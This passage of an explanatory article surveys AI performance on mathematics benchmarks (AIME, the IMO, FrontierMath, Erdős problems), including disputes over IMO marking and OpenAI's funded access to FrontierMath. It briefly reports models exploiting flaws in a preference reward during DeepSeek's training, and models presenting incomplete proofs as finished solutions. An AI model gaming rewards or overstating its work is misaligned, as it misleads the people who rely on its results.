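These weaknesses matter most for close comparisons. Models' rankings on the AIME and on two university-run contests had a correlation above 0.8, so a small exam can still separate strong models from weak ones. The rise from GPT-4o's 12% to o1's 74% is far too large to be chance, and contamination on the scale MathArena found would account for only a fraction of it.

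### Perfect scores

In *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (December 2025), OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 scored 100% on the 2025 AIME without tools, up from 94% for GPT-5.1. By then the questions had been public for ten months, so the score alone can't rule out memorization. Vals AI ran GPT-5.2 eight times on a set of 60 questions and measured 96.9% accuracy, or about 15 wrong answers in 480. The top model on its list in April 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, got about nine wrong. Vals AI has since stopped running the exam on new models.

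The last few errors on AIME were a poor guide to which problems models could not solve. Epoch AI looked at the hardest AIME questions in MathArena's results, on which GPT-5 scored 69%, and found that it had solved each of them at least once in four attempts.

MathArena also retired its contest benchmarks and moved to research questions. Deveci and Ataman (2025), in *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, examined 52 benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had reported, and found that a company tends to stop using a test once its models do well on it. Researchers still use the AIME for smaller models. *USA* (2026), a paper on training language agents, uses the 2025 exam and notes that its answers are whole numbers, which a program can match exactly.

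### Does progress follow what can be checked?

An answer key makes mathematics easy to grade and also easy to train on. A laboratory can have a model attempt millions of contest problems and check the answers at almost no cost, which it cannot do with business plans. If the training works as well as DeepSeek's results suggest, models should improve faster at mathematics than at work that is hard to check. Researchers also have the most scores for subjects that are easy to grade, so published results will tend to exaggerate how fast AI is improving overall.

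DeepSeek met this limit even within mathematics, where it left proofs out of its training questions because it had no good way to tell whether they were correct. It names writing as another task for which a reliable reward is hard to build. Software engineering tasks could be checked with tests, but these took so long to run that DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on such tasks, and R1 was not much better at them than DeepSeek's previous model.

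R1's scores at successive stages of training show the same pattern. A stage that mainly rewarded checkable answers raised the AIME score from 59.0% to 74.0%, while the score on ArenaHard, where a language model judges replies to open-ended requests, fell from 77.0 to 73.2. The final stage added rewards from a model of human preferences. The ArenaHard score then rose from 75.6 to 92.3, while the AIME score barely changed. Part of the ArenaHard gain may come from similarity between the training data and the test, because DeepSeek built its preference data with a judging prompt taken from ArenaHard. DeepSeek also limited the preference rewards to the last 400 of the 1,700 steps, because it found that with more steps the model began to exploit flaws in the reward.

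Epoch AI based a forecast on this in a 2025 essay. It argued that reinforcement learning works best on tasks where a model has read plenty of relevant text and a computer can easily check the result. Most paid work doesn't meet both conditions. In video editing, for example, few people have written down what makes a cut look right, and a skilled person has to spend time judging each attempt. Epoch AI gave a 3-in-5 chance that by the end of 2027 AI would prove or disprove arbitrary mathematical statements better than any human mathematician. It expected AI that could reliably take over office work on a computer to come significantly later.

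The opposing view is that the methods are general and the gains just appear first in mathematics. o1 beat GPT-4o in programming contests and in 54 of the 57 subjects of MMLU, a broad exam of academic and professional knowledge. But all of these have checkable answers, so the results don't show whether the gains extend to tasks without them. OpenAI also had people compare replies to open-ended requests. They strongly preferred replies from o1-preview, an early version of o1, for data analysis, coding and mathematics, but did not prefer them for some language tasks.

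Both views predict that mathematics will improve first, but they disagree about how long other work will take to follow. GPT-5.2's results offer some evidence that the delay can be short. On GDPval, a test in which human experts compare AI work with that of professionals in 44 occupations, GPT-5.2 won or tied 70.9% of comparisons. GPT-5, released four months earlier and already near the maximum AIME score, won or tied 38.8%. The tasks include presentations and spreadsheets, which can't be graded with an answer key. But the tasks are well specified, and OpenAI had worked specifically on presentations and spreadsheets, so the gain need not have come from better mathematical reasoning.

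The question was still open in August 2026. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) reports that models had improved at puzzles from an undisclosed game they had probably never trained on, and that they were nearly as good at rebuilding software in rare programming languages as in common ones. Epoch AI considers it entirely possible that models are now "getting better at everything all at once", but finds the evidence less clear for tasks that are harder to verify. The puzzle and software results don't resolve that uncertainty, because a computer can check a puzzle solution or a working program almost as easily as an AIME answer.

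## The International Mathematical Olympiad: comparing AI with human contestants

Every problem at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) requires a proof, which can't be graded against an answer key. Under the IMO's *Regulations*, each country can enter up to six school students. They get four and a half hours to work on three problems on each of two consecutive days, and may bring only writing and drawing instruments. A complete proof earns seven points, so a perfect score is 42.

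*IMO 2026 Solution Notes* (Evan Chen, 2026) reproduces the last problem of the 2026 contest, which gives an idea of the style. A sequence starts with any whole number greater than 1, and each new term is the smallest larger number that shares a factor other than 1 with each earlier term. Starting from 15, this gives 15, 18, 20, 24, 30, 36, 40, 42, 45, 48, 50 and so on, with each term 30 more than the one eight places before it. Contestants had to prove that every starting number leads to a repeating pattern of this kind. A computer can produce any number of examples, but they would not prove the result for every starting number.

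The jury of team leaders approves a marking scheme for each problem before the exam. Each team's leaders and a group of markers from the host country, called coordinators, then assess the proofs separately and must agree on a whole number of points. If they can't, the dispute goes to more senior coordinators and finally to the jury.

Normally at most half the contestants win medals, with gold, silver and bronze in the ratio 1:2:3, so about one in twelve gets gold. The gold cut-off depends on how that year's contestants did. It was 35 points in 2025 and 29 in 2026, so a score of 30 would have won gold only in 2026.

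The IMO suited AI developers because its rules call for problems that no other contest has used, and everyone involved keeps them secret until the exam, which reduces the risk that a model has seen them in training. The contest also already has expert markers and several hundred students to compare models with. Its problems take much longer to solve than those on earlier tests. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) includes an estimate by Alexander Wei of OpenAI that a top human solver needs about 0.1 minutes for a GSM8K question, 1 for MATH, 10 for the AIME and 100 for the IMO.

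Researchers saw the contest as a goal for AI well before language models could attempt it. Quanta Magazine's *At the Math Olympiad, Computers Prepare to Go for the Gold* (2020) suggested that the 2020 olympiad might be the last without an AI competitor, a prediction that was about four years too early. In November 2023 the trading firm XTX Markets set up the AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize, a $10 million fund. It reserved $5 million for the first publicly shared model to reach the gold-medal standard, which excluded the unreleased systems that reached it first.

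### Results from 2024 to 2026

| Year | System | Points | Gold cut-off | Who marked the proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 (Google DeepMind) | 28 | 29 | Two mathematicians, for the company |
| 2025 | Gemini Deep Think (Google DeepMind) | 35 | 35 | IMO coordinators |
| 2025 | Experimental model (OpenAI) | 35 | 35 | Three former medallists, for the company |
| 2026 | dots-note-3.0 (Xiaohongshu) | 42 | 29 | IMO organizers, according to the company |
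| 2026 | Celia (Huawei) | 42 | 29 | – |

Google DeepMind's 2024 score came from two specialized systems. AlphaGeometry 2 combines a language model with a program that applies the laws of geometry to work out everything that follows from the known facts. When the program gets stuck, the language model suggests an extra point or line to add to the diagram. AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean. It learned by reinforcement learning, receiving a reward when Lean accepted a proof. Science Media Centre Spain says it trained on millions of problems it had formulated itself. During the contest it also trained on variations of the problem it was trying to solve, which is one reason it needed so long.

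People first translated the six problems into formal language by hand. AlphaGeometry 2 then solved one within 19 seconds, while AlphaProof took three days in total to solve three others, according to Skuse. Those three included the hardest problem of the year, which only five students had solved. The markers were Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, and Joseph Myers, who had chaired the committee that selected the problems. Lean had already checked the logic of AlphaProof's proofs, so there was little room to dispute their validity.

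Ordinary language models had no such check. In *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues on the MathArena team gave leading reasoning models the six problems from that spring's USA Mathematical Olympiad within hours of the problems' release. The contest has the same format as the IMO. Expert human markers scored the proofs, and every model in the first round averaged less than 5%, including DeepSeek's R1, which had scored 79.8% on the 2024 AIME. The models skipped steps or relied on unjustified claims, and usually presented the result as a finished solution.

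The problems were harder than the AIME's, so the two scores aren't directly comparable. But the result also fits these models' training. Developers had rewarded them for correct final answers, which does nothing to discourage gaps in the argument.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model that the team added soon afterwards, did better, scoring about 25%. In May Google announced that a version with its Deep Think mode had solved one of the harder problems on the same exam. According to Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025), even the models that did badly in March had seemed to have much of what they needed to do well, and small improvements had looked likely to be enough.

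In July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved the first five IMO problems in ordinary language and within the time limit. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) explains that Google's system explored several possible solutions in parallel and combined them. Google had trained it further on theorem proving, given it a collection of good solutions to other problems, and added general hints about IMO problems to its instructions.

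OpenAI gave fewer details. Its researchers said the model was general-purpose, had no tools or internet access, and used new techniques for tasks whose results are hard to check. The model did have some special preparation, since they had collected high-quality mathematical data and trained it on them. In an interview with Scientific American, *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025), Sheryl Hsu of OpenAI said the new techniques included ways to grade work that has no single right answer. If so, OpenAI had overcome the obstacle that led DeepSeek to leave proofs out of its training.

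Neither system solved the sixth problem, which was to find the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can cover a 2025-by-2025 grid while leaving exactly one bare square in each row and column. An obvious arrangement uses 4,048 tiles, and the best uses 2,112. OpenAI's model submitted no answer, and Wei said it "knew" that it did not have a correct one. Recognizing this would be a clear improvement on the models of four months earlier, though the evidence is OpenAI's own account.

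OpenAI and Google based their gold-medal claims on different kinds of marking. OpenAI hired three former medallists, who marked each proof independently and then had to agree. Google said that IMO coordinators had graded its proofs by the same criteria as the students', and the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed the score of 35. Some people involved in the marking objected to this sort of claim. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* describes company representatives walking around the closing party with laptops, asking coordinators to judge proofs on the spot. In *IMO 2025*, sragavan99 (2025), one of the year's problem setters, called claims of official grading "misrepresentations at best", because consulting a few individual markers is not the same as following the full procedure.

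The full procedure matters most for incomplete proofs, where markers have to decide how many points to deduct for a gap. Myers and Buzzard (2025) had discussed this online in late June, less than three weeks before the contest. Myers pointed out that a fair comparison needs the students' marking schemes, which the IMO does not publish, so developers should already have been talking to the organizers. The issue is less serious for the ten solutions that the two companies claimed in 2025, because they are public and Epoch AI found no logical gaps in them. The scores therefore look sound, even if describing them as "officially graded" was an overstatement.

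In 2026 two Chinese companies, Huawei and the social media company Xiaohongshu (known in English as RedNote), announced perfect scores. Only seven of the 666 human contestants matched them, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. Companies received the problems after the students had sat the exam and had a fixed time to submit solutions. Xiaohongshu said that it had allowed no human intervention and that the IMO's organizers had graded its solutions. Huawei, in its quoted remarks, didn't say who had graded its solutions. Richard Chen (2026) reports in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that Xiaohongshu's model, dots-note-3.0, was the lightest of the three in its family.

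Other models did as well without an official entry. Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, gave the problems to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, and reported that all four scored 42 points. *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents*, by the coding-tool company Cline, describes a test of eight models in which markers did not know which model had written which proof. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 30, one point above the gold cut-off, for 12 cents. Claude Fable 5 cost roughly $17, about 140 times as much. These tests are informal, but they suggest that the olympiad is close to saturated for leading models.

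### Were the conditions comparable?

Terence Tao, a mathematician and former IMO gold medallist, responded to the 2025 announcements by imagining changes to the students' exam. The team leader could give them days instead of hours, or rewrite the problems in a more convenient form. The students could use computer algebra, proof software or the internet. They could work as a team, take hints from the leader, or each write a solution and let the leader submit only the best one. If none of the students succeeded, the team could quietly withdraw. Tao thought that students who might not reliably win bronze under normal rules could win gold with some of these changes. He therefore declined to comment on any self-reported result whose methods the company had not disclosed in advance.

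Several of these changes resemble what AI developers did. The 2024 systems had days of computing time, translated problems and proof software. Google's 2025 model was given general hints and worked on several approaches at once. The possibility of quiet withdrawal affects the whole record, because companies can keep bad results private, whereas the IMO publishes even a student's score of zero.

Submitting only the best of several attempts can raise a score substantially. Suppose a student has an even chance of solving each problem and earns either seven points or none. The student will average 21 points, far below gold. If six such students work independently and submit a correct solution whenever any of them finds one, the chance of solving a given problem rises to 1 − (1/2)⁶, or about 98%, and the average score to about 41. Real students would gain less, because they would tend to fail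 on the same hard problems and someone would have to recognize the correct solution. In Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*, Emily Riehl, a mathematician at Johns Hopkins University, raises this objection about AI systems, which often generate many solutions and pick the one they rate highest.

Evidence suggests that such choices made a large difference in 2025. Balunovic and colleagues on the MathArena team tested publicly available models on that year's problems. For each answer, a model wrote 32 solutions and judged them against one another in a knockout tournament. The team thought this helped considerably, but every model still scored below 40%, with Gemini 2.5 Pro scoring highest. Researchers at UCLA then reported that the same model solved five of the six problems with a more elaborate scaffold and no further training. Their prompts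 for two problems included hints about which method to use, such as induction, so part of the improvement came from people.

Dolinar said the IMO could confirm that the proofs from the companies' systems were correct, but could not validate how much computing power the companies had used, whether people had helped, or whether anyone could reproduce the results. Students work under invigilators, who can vouch for how they produced their proofs.

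*Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* accepts that Tao's objections are valid but argues that they matter less than they seem to. AI companies can also run many copies of a model in parallel in ordinary use, so there is no obvious reason to forbid this in a test. Even with most of the extra help on Tao's list, almost every high school student would still score zero. On this view, the conditions matter mainly for comparing one model with another.

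This is a good reply to the question of whether machines can write olympiad proofs at all, but it does not justify the comparison with human contestants. Only 26 of the 630 students in 2025 scored more than 35, but this doesn't mean that either model would have beaten nearly all the others under equal conditions, and it is not clear what equal conditions would be. The 2026 results make secret human help a less likely explanation, because outsiders could run released models themselves. Those results also answer part of the question about cost.

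The 2025 medals are also a flawed measure of progress because five of that year's six problems were unusually easy. Evan Chen, who coaches the US team, rated those five between 5 and 25 on his difficulty scale, and the hardest problem 50. The IMO had set five problems that easy only once before since 2000. The two gold-medal systems of 2025 did not solve the hardest problem, so they solved nothing as difficult as the problem rated 40 that AlphaProof, the silver-medal system, had solved in 2024. Epoch AI concluded that the unlucky choice of problems had given the new models little chance to show a new ability.

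The total also doesn't show that different problems were difficult for people and machines. The first problem of 2025 was the easiest for students, who could see from a diagram that one of the lines must run along a side of a triangle. None of the publicly available models that MathArena tested solved it. The gold-medal systems did, but they needed paragraphs of algebra for a step that Chen's solution covers in a sentence. Epoch AI thinks this reflects weak spatial intuition, which longer reasoning can partly make up for.

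### Medals and research

Many mathematicians doubted in 2025 that an olympiad medal was strong evidence of research ability. Riehl noted that a research problem can take nine years instead of nine hours. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London recalled arriving at Cambridge as a student with a gold medal and being "in no position to help any of the research mathematicians there". Gary Marcus argued in *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?* that the contest tests skills sometimes useful in original mathematics but far from the most important.

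Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, asked whether the medals meant that an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was clearly on the horizon, and answered "Obviously not" (quoted in Willison, 2025). He listed long-term planning, consistency and unclear rewards among the likely obstacles, but allowed that some or all of them might soon be overcome. Sixteen months later, in November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the hypothesis with Claude, and Lean checked every step of the proof.

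Litt's reasoning still holds up, since nobody could have deduced that proof from five olympiad solutions. But the human comparison misled people about how far the models had to go. As a student, Buzzard lacked years of reading, which a language model largely gets from training. Models instead lacked the ability to keep a long argument free of mistakes, and the 2025 olympiad offered some evidence about that ability. Each system could submit only one solution per problem, and all five solutions from each system were complete. Epoch AI regarded this reliability as the real achievement, because people can recognize a valid proof written in ordinary language but no program can check one. The same is true of much other work, though the olympiad evidence covered only problems of easy to medium difficulty.

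According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, the medals also led to research indirectly, by persuading mathematicians to try models they had dismissed as too error-prone. These mathematicians found that the models could help with new results. Ernest Ryu, who solved his optimization problem with ChatGPT that October, was one of those who started paying closer attention after the olympiad.

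## FrontierMath: a private test written by mathematicians

FrontierMath is a set of several hundred unpublished mathematics problems, most of which would take a specialist hours or days. Epoch AI released the first version in November 2024, when leading models already scored above 90% on GSM8K and MATH. Epoch wanted problems close to real research that a program could mark as easily as an AIME paper. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) describes a collaboration with more than 60 mathematicians, including professors, olympiad problem writers and Fields medallists. Timothy Gowers, who reviewed some of the problems, said they "looked like things I had no idea how to solve". The team tested six models, including GPT-4o, o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and none solved more than 2% of the problems.

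Each problem had to be new, to prevent contamination, and its answer had to be something a program can check, such as a whole number, a matrix or a formula. The answers are large or complicated. Reviewers looked for shortcuts, aiming for less than a 1% chance that a model could guess an answer without doing the mathematics.

Epoch AI sorts the problems into four tiers. According to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, the first three range from undergraduate problems to exploratory ones suited to an advanced graduate student, and Tier 4 is research-level mathematics. Tiers 1–3 originally had 300 problems. Epoch AI added 50 more as Tier 4 in July 2025, after models had begun to make progress on the others.

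During the test, a model can reason at length and run short Python programs. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* gives the current rules. The model has a budget of 1,000,000 tokens and must answer in its next message if it uses 660,000 of them. It submits its answer as a small Python function and earns one point if the answer is correct and none otherwise.

### Turning a research question into a number

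Epoch AI's *FrontierMath problems* presents five sample problems with solutions. One is to find a polynomial *p*(*x*) of degree 19 for which the curve *p*(*x*) = *p*(*y*) breaks into at least three pieces, not all of them straight lines.

The line *x* = *y* is always one piece, because the equation holds whenever *x* and *y* are equal. For most polynomials, the remaining solutions form a single second piece. The polynomial *x*¹⁹ gives 19 straight lines over the complex numbers, which the problem rules out. The solver has to find a polynomial between these two extremes.

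The published solution is based on how the 19 roots of *p*(*x*) = *z* trade places as *z* travels around a loop in the complex plane. A 1911 theorem by William Burnside severely limits the possible patterns, because 19 is prime. A counting argument then leaves only the Chebyshev polynomial *T*₁₉, which turns cos *θ* into cos 19*θ*, and its rescaled versions.

So far the answer is a family of polynomials, which would be awkward to mark. The setter therefore also required *p* to be odd, with real coefficients, a leading coefficient of 1, and an *x* coefficient of −19. Only *p*(*x*) = 2*T*₁₉(*x*/2) meets all the conditions. The final answer is the single number *p*(19) = 1,876,572,071,974,094,803,391,179.

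Nobody will guess a 25-digit number, but a model could still guess the polynomial. If *x* = 2 cos *θ* and *y* = 2 cos *φ*, then *p*(*x*) = *p*(*y*) becomes cos 19*θ* = cos 19*φ*, which holds whenever *φ* differs from *θ* by a multiple of 2π/19. A difference of zero gives the line *x* = *y*, and the other 18 differences pair up into nine curves, for a total of ten pieces. A model that can recall Chebyshev polynomials can check this in a few lines and compute *p*(19) with a short program. It would get full marks without proving that no other polynomial works, which is the hard part of the solution.

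Early models seem to have done this often. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, is quoted in Second Thoughts' *LLMs Fight With Both Hands Tied Behind Their Back* on the problems models had solved by then. Only about 10% were in Tier 3, and he thought that most of those solutions, and many in Tier 2, came from "heuristic shortcuts rather than genuine mathematical understanding". The problems also vary in how well they resist guessing. In a comment on *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a contributor who wrote another sample problem recalled treating resistance to guessing as a critical constraint, while Daniel Litt, who also contributed, had not fully taken in that requirement.

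The post's author, a former olympiad silver medallist, argues that the answer format makes the scores hard to interpret. OpenAI had reported 32% for its small model o3-mini, but the author could not get the model to solve a single recent IMO problem. It did somewhat worse on a Hungarian school contest than the author had done in ninth grade. The author had helped choose problems for contests with numerical answers, and had found it surprisingly hard to make such problems creative. OpenAI gave the model far more computing time than ordinary users get, which explains some of the mismatch. But Glazer had also expected a model that scored 25% on FrontierMath to do very well at the IMO, so even the test's main developer could not predict skill at proofs from the score.

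Marking only the final answer can also hide partial progress. Bartosz Naskręcki wrote a Tier 4 problem with a seven-step solution and analysed 11 attempts at it. Only one reached the right number, but together the attempts covered most of the solution.

### OpenAI's access to the problems

On 20 December 2024, six weeks after FrontierMath came out, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had scored 25%. The same day, a revised version of the FrontierMath paper thanked OpenAI for its support. Neither OpenAI nor Epoch AI had publicly disclosed this support before. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* recounts a complaint that many of the mathematicians had not known about it. They had signed agreements to keep the problems confidential, and most reportedly believed that only Epoch AI would use them.

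Epoch AI described the terms in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It could see the questions and solutions, while Epoch AI needed written permission to show them to anyone else. Before the November launch, Epoch AI had asked for permission to name its sponsor, but it got permission only shortly before the o3 announcement. The contract had not stopped Epoch AI from telling contributors that an AI company was paying, and Epoch AI admitted that it should have told them more systematically. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI wrote that "we should have pushed harder" for openness from the start.

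Besiroglu also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems, but outsiders could not check this. Such a promise also would not stop a company from testing many experimental models on the problems and keeping the methods that scored best. Choosing methods this way can gradually tune a model to a test without training on it, and OpenAI's competitors could not do the same.

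The main safeguard was a holdout set of 50 problems for which OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions. Epoch AI was still finalizing this set when it published the clarification, so it could not have been used to check the original o3 result. In April 2025 Epoch AI ran its own test of o3, which scored below 25%, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3*. For o3-mini, Epoch AI found a score of 11%, while OpenAI had reported 32%. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* offers several innocent explanations: OpenAI may have used a stronger scaffold or more computing power, or tested on an earlier set of 180 problems instead of the later 290. Glazer, who had seen the reasoning behind o3-mini's high score, reported that the model used its extra time to catch its own errors. That supports the explanation that OpenAI used more computing power, but it also means the public could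 not obtain the performance OpenAI had advertised.

Later results give some evidence about whether access helped. By early 2026 OpenAI had the questions for all 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3 and the solutions to 237 of them. In Tier 4 it had 28 of the 48 private problems, with their solutions, and Epoch AI withheld the other 20. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that on Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the rest. On Tier 4, it solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had and 55% of those withheld. Neither difference was statistically significant.

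An earlier model had shown the same pattern on Tier 4. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro solved 5 of the 28 visible problems and 10 of the 20 hidden ones. The hidden problems may be easier, so this result can't rule out a small advantage, but a model trained on the answers to the visible problems would be expected to do better on those. Anthropic had no access, and its models later scored nearly 90% on Tier 4. The dispute damaged trust in Epoch AI's handling of the arrangement more than trust in the scores.

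### How much was within reach in 2025?

By April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini could solve about 20% of the problems, Scientific American reports. To measure how well people do, Epoch AI invited about 40 strong undergraduates and subject specialists to a competition at MIT. They worked in eight teams with internet access and had four and a half hours for 23 problems. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* reports that the average team scored 19% and o4-mini scored 22%. Between them, the teams solved 35% of the problems, including every one that o4-mini solved.

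The competition had a larger share of Tier 3 problems than the full test. Adjusting for this raised the human average to about 30% and the combined score to 52%. But the same adjustment gave o4-mini about 37%, and it had scored only 19% on the full test, so the adjusted human scores may well be too high too. The competition used problems suited to the people taking part, who had far less time than a researcher would normally spend. It showed that a model could do about as well as a good team under those conditions, but not that it had reached the level of the mathematicians who wrote the problems.

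By October the best score in a single run had risen to 29%. Greg Burnham at Epoch AI wanted to know how many more problems the models could solve if they had enough attempts. In Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025), he ran GPT-5 on Tiers 1–3 32 times and counted the problems that it had solved at least once:

| Runs | Solved at least once | Gain from doubling |
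|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | – |
| 2 | 35% | 5.4 points |
| 4 | 39% | 4.5 points |
| 8 | 43% | 3.3 points |
| 16 | 45% | 2.1 points |
| 32 | 46% | 1.5 points |

Each doubling of the number of runs raised the share of problems solved by about one percentage point less than the previous doubling had, which suggested a limit below 50%. If the gains had stayed constant, enough runs would eventually have solved every problem. Burnham then gave the model 100 more attempts at each of ten unsolved problems, and it solved none of them.

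Different models mostly solved the same problems. Together, they solved 165 of 290 problems (57%) across all the runs Epoch AI had on file. The main exception was ChatGPT Agent, which solved 14 problems that no other model had. It was also the only model that could search the web, so some of the difficulty evidently lay in knowing obscure results rather than in reasoning.

Burnham estimated the ceiling at 70% by adding about 7 points for further runs of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent and 6 for the remaining models. He assumed that up to 10% of the problems contained errors, so about 20% were probably too hard for the models at the time.

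Scores rose quickly after that. Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 38% on Tiers 1–3, and in December 2025 OpenAI reported 40.3% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. Tier 4 scores rose even faster. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* reported 10% for that model in October, and GPT-5.2 Pro reached 31% in early 2026. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 Tier 4 problems, including four that no earlier model had solved. Earlier models had solved the other 11 at least once, so most of its score came from reliably solving problems that they had solved only occasionally. GPT-5.4 Pro then raised the records to 50% on Tiers 1–3 and 38% on Tier 4.

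### The audit of June 2026

In 2024 Besiroglu and colleagues gave a random sample of the problems a second review and found errors in about 1 in 20. Some errors found later were in the public examples. One sample problem contained a formula that made no sense as written. Nobody had reported it in the four months since publication, although it took five minutes to spot, according to the post on over-updating. In January 2026 Epoch AI found that it had misstated another public problem. Several models had correctly answered the problem as stated, but their answer did not match the stored one.

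On 11 May 2026 Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of FrontierMath problems, and that it believed most of the flags were valid. After people checked the flags, Epoch released a second version on 12 June. It had corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12, so the audit affected 42% of the benchmark. The new version has 295 problems in Tiers 1–3 and 43 in Tier 4. Expert peer review had missed most of the errors, probably because checking a problem that takes days to solve is nearly as much work as solving it.

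Scores on the new version were far higher. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports 87% and 88% for Anthropic's Fable 5, and about 75% on Tier 4 for GPT-5.5. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported 97.6% on Tier 4 for its new model.

| Date | Model | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 | Version | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Best of six models | under 2% | – | old | Besiroglu and colleagues |
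| December 2024 | o3 (OpenAI's own test) | 25% | – | old | TechRepublic |
| April 2025 | o4-mini | about 20% | – | old | Scientific American |
| October 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 29% | 10% | old | Epoch AI |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 38% | 19% | old | Epoch AI |
| Early 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 50% | 38% | old | Epoch AI |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 87% | 88% | new | The Decoder |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | – | 97.6% | new | OpenAI |

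The jump between the sixth and seventh rows reflects both better models and a corrected test. The Decoder's article also combines the two effects when it compares Fable 5's 88% with Opus 4.5's score of below 10% in early 2026, when only the old version existed. When Epoch AI ran existing models on the corrected problems, their scores all rose while the rankings stayed broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. Since those models had not changed, the corrections must have raised their scores.

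Changes in the test conditions are a less likely cause. Epoch AI lists the same prompt, Python tools and token limit for the last runs on the old version as for the new one. Older scores are harder to compare because Epoch AI raised the token limit tenfold in November 2025. In an earlier trial, that change alone had lifted GPT-5's score from 25% to 29%. Epoch AI also tested a few models by hand on their makers' websites, where some could search the web.

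A rough calculation shows how much the repairs could affect scores. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 18 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems in the old version, and the audit corrected or removed 19 Tier 4 problems. If the model failed all 19 because of the errors, it solved 18 of the 29 sound problems, or 62%. The same assumption raises its score on Tiers 1–3, where the audit affected 128 problems, from 50% to about 90%. These estimates are near the upper limit, because a model may sometimes have got the expected answer despite an error. The repairs alone therefore probably do not explain Fable 5's 88% on Tier 4, but they could in principle explain the whole increase on Tiers 1–3.

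The audit also casts doubt on Burnham's estimate of what was within reach. It left 57% of the problems in Tiers 1–3 unchanged, the same share that models had solved at least once by October 2025. The match is partly luck, since some of the sound problems were presumably too hard for models at the time. But a faulty problem looks just like a very hard one when a model fails it 132 times in a row. Many of the problems that seemed out of reach may have been impossible to answer correctly, and the models of 2025 were probably better than their scores suggested.

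### Forty-one problems

Two of the 43 problems left in Tier 4 are public, so models are scored on the other 41. Astra's 97.6% means 40 correct answers, and the 87.8% that OpenAI lists for both Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, means 36. Astra's lead of 9.8 percentage points is therefore a difference of four problems.

If the two results are independent, Newcombe's method, a standard way to compare proportions in small samples, gives a 95% confidence interval of about −2.5 to +23 percentage points for Astra's lead over Fable. The data are therefore compatible with either a large lead for Astra or a slight lead for Fable.

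The models attempted the same problems, however, so it is better to compare them only on the problems that one solved and the other did not. Either Astra solved everything that Fable 5 solved plus four more, a split of four to zero, or Astra's one failure was on a problem that Fable 5 solved, which makes the split five to one. Two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven 12.5% of the time in the first case and about 22% of the time in the second, so neither result meets the usual 5% standard.

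A model can also solve different problems on repeated runs. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two runs of GPT-5 Pro in October 2025 that each solved six problems, with eight different problems solved in total. OpenAI reports each model's best score at any effort setting, which favours lucky runs, especially for models with more settings.

Larger gaps between models are still meaningful. Claude Opus 5 solved 30 of the 41, and the interval for Astra's lead over it runs from about 9 to 40 points. But Tier 4 is now saturated among the very best models, just over a year after Epoch AI added it to keep the benchmark challenging. Epoch AI has extended FrontierMath with two collections of unsolved problems, Open Problems and FrontierMath Erdős, which have no stored solutions that a company could have seen.

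## Erdős problems and First Proof: testing on research questions without published answers

A test with stored answers, such as FrontierMath's four tiers, can only contain questions that somebody has already answered. By September 2026, few of those questions could still challenge the best models, and evaluators had already begun to use research questions with no published answer. A model can't have memorized the answer to such a question, and mathematicians may want a correct solution for its own sake.

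Marking is much harder, though, because there is no stored answer to compare with. An unsolved problem may also have no solution of the expected kind, so the highest possible score is unknown. A published solution soon enters the training data of later models, so an open problem is a fair test only until someone solves it.

### Thomas Bloom's list

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős (1913–1996) posed problems throughout his life, many of them in number theory and combinatorics (the study of finite structures such as networks), and offered cash prizes for some. In 2023 Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, started a website to collect them. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports a total of 1,217 problems, of which 652 remained unsolved. Many can be stated in a line or two, so anyone with a chatbot can try to solve one. By the end of 2025 these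 attempts had made the list an informal benchmark.

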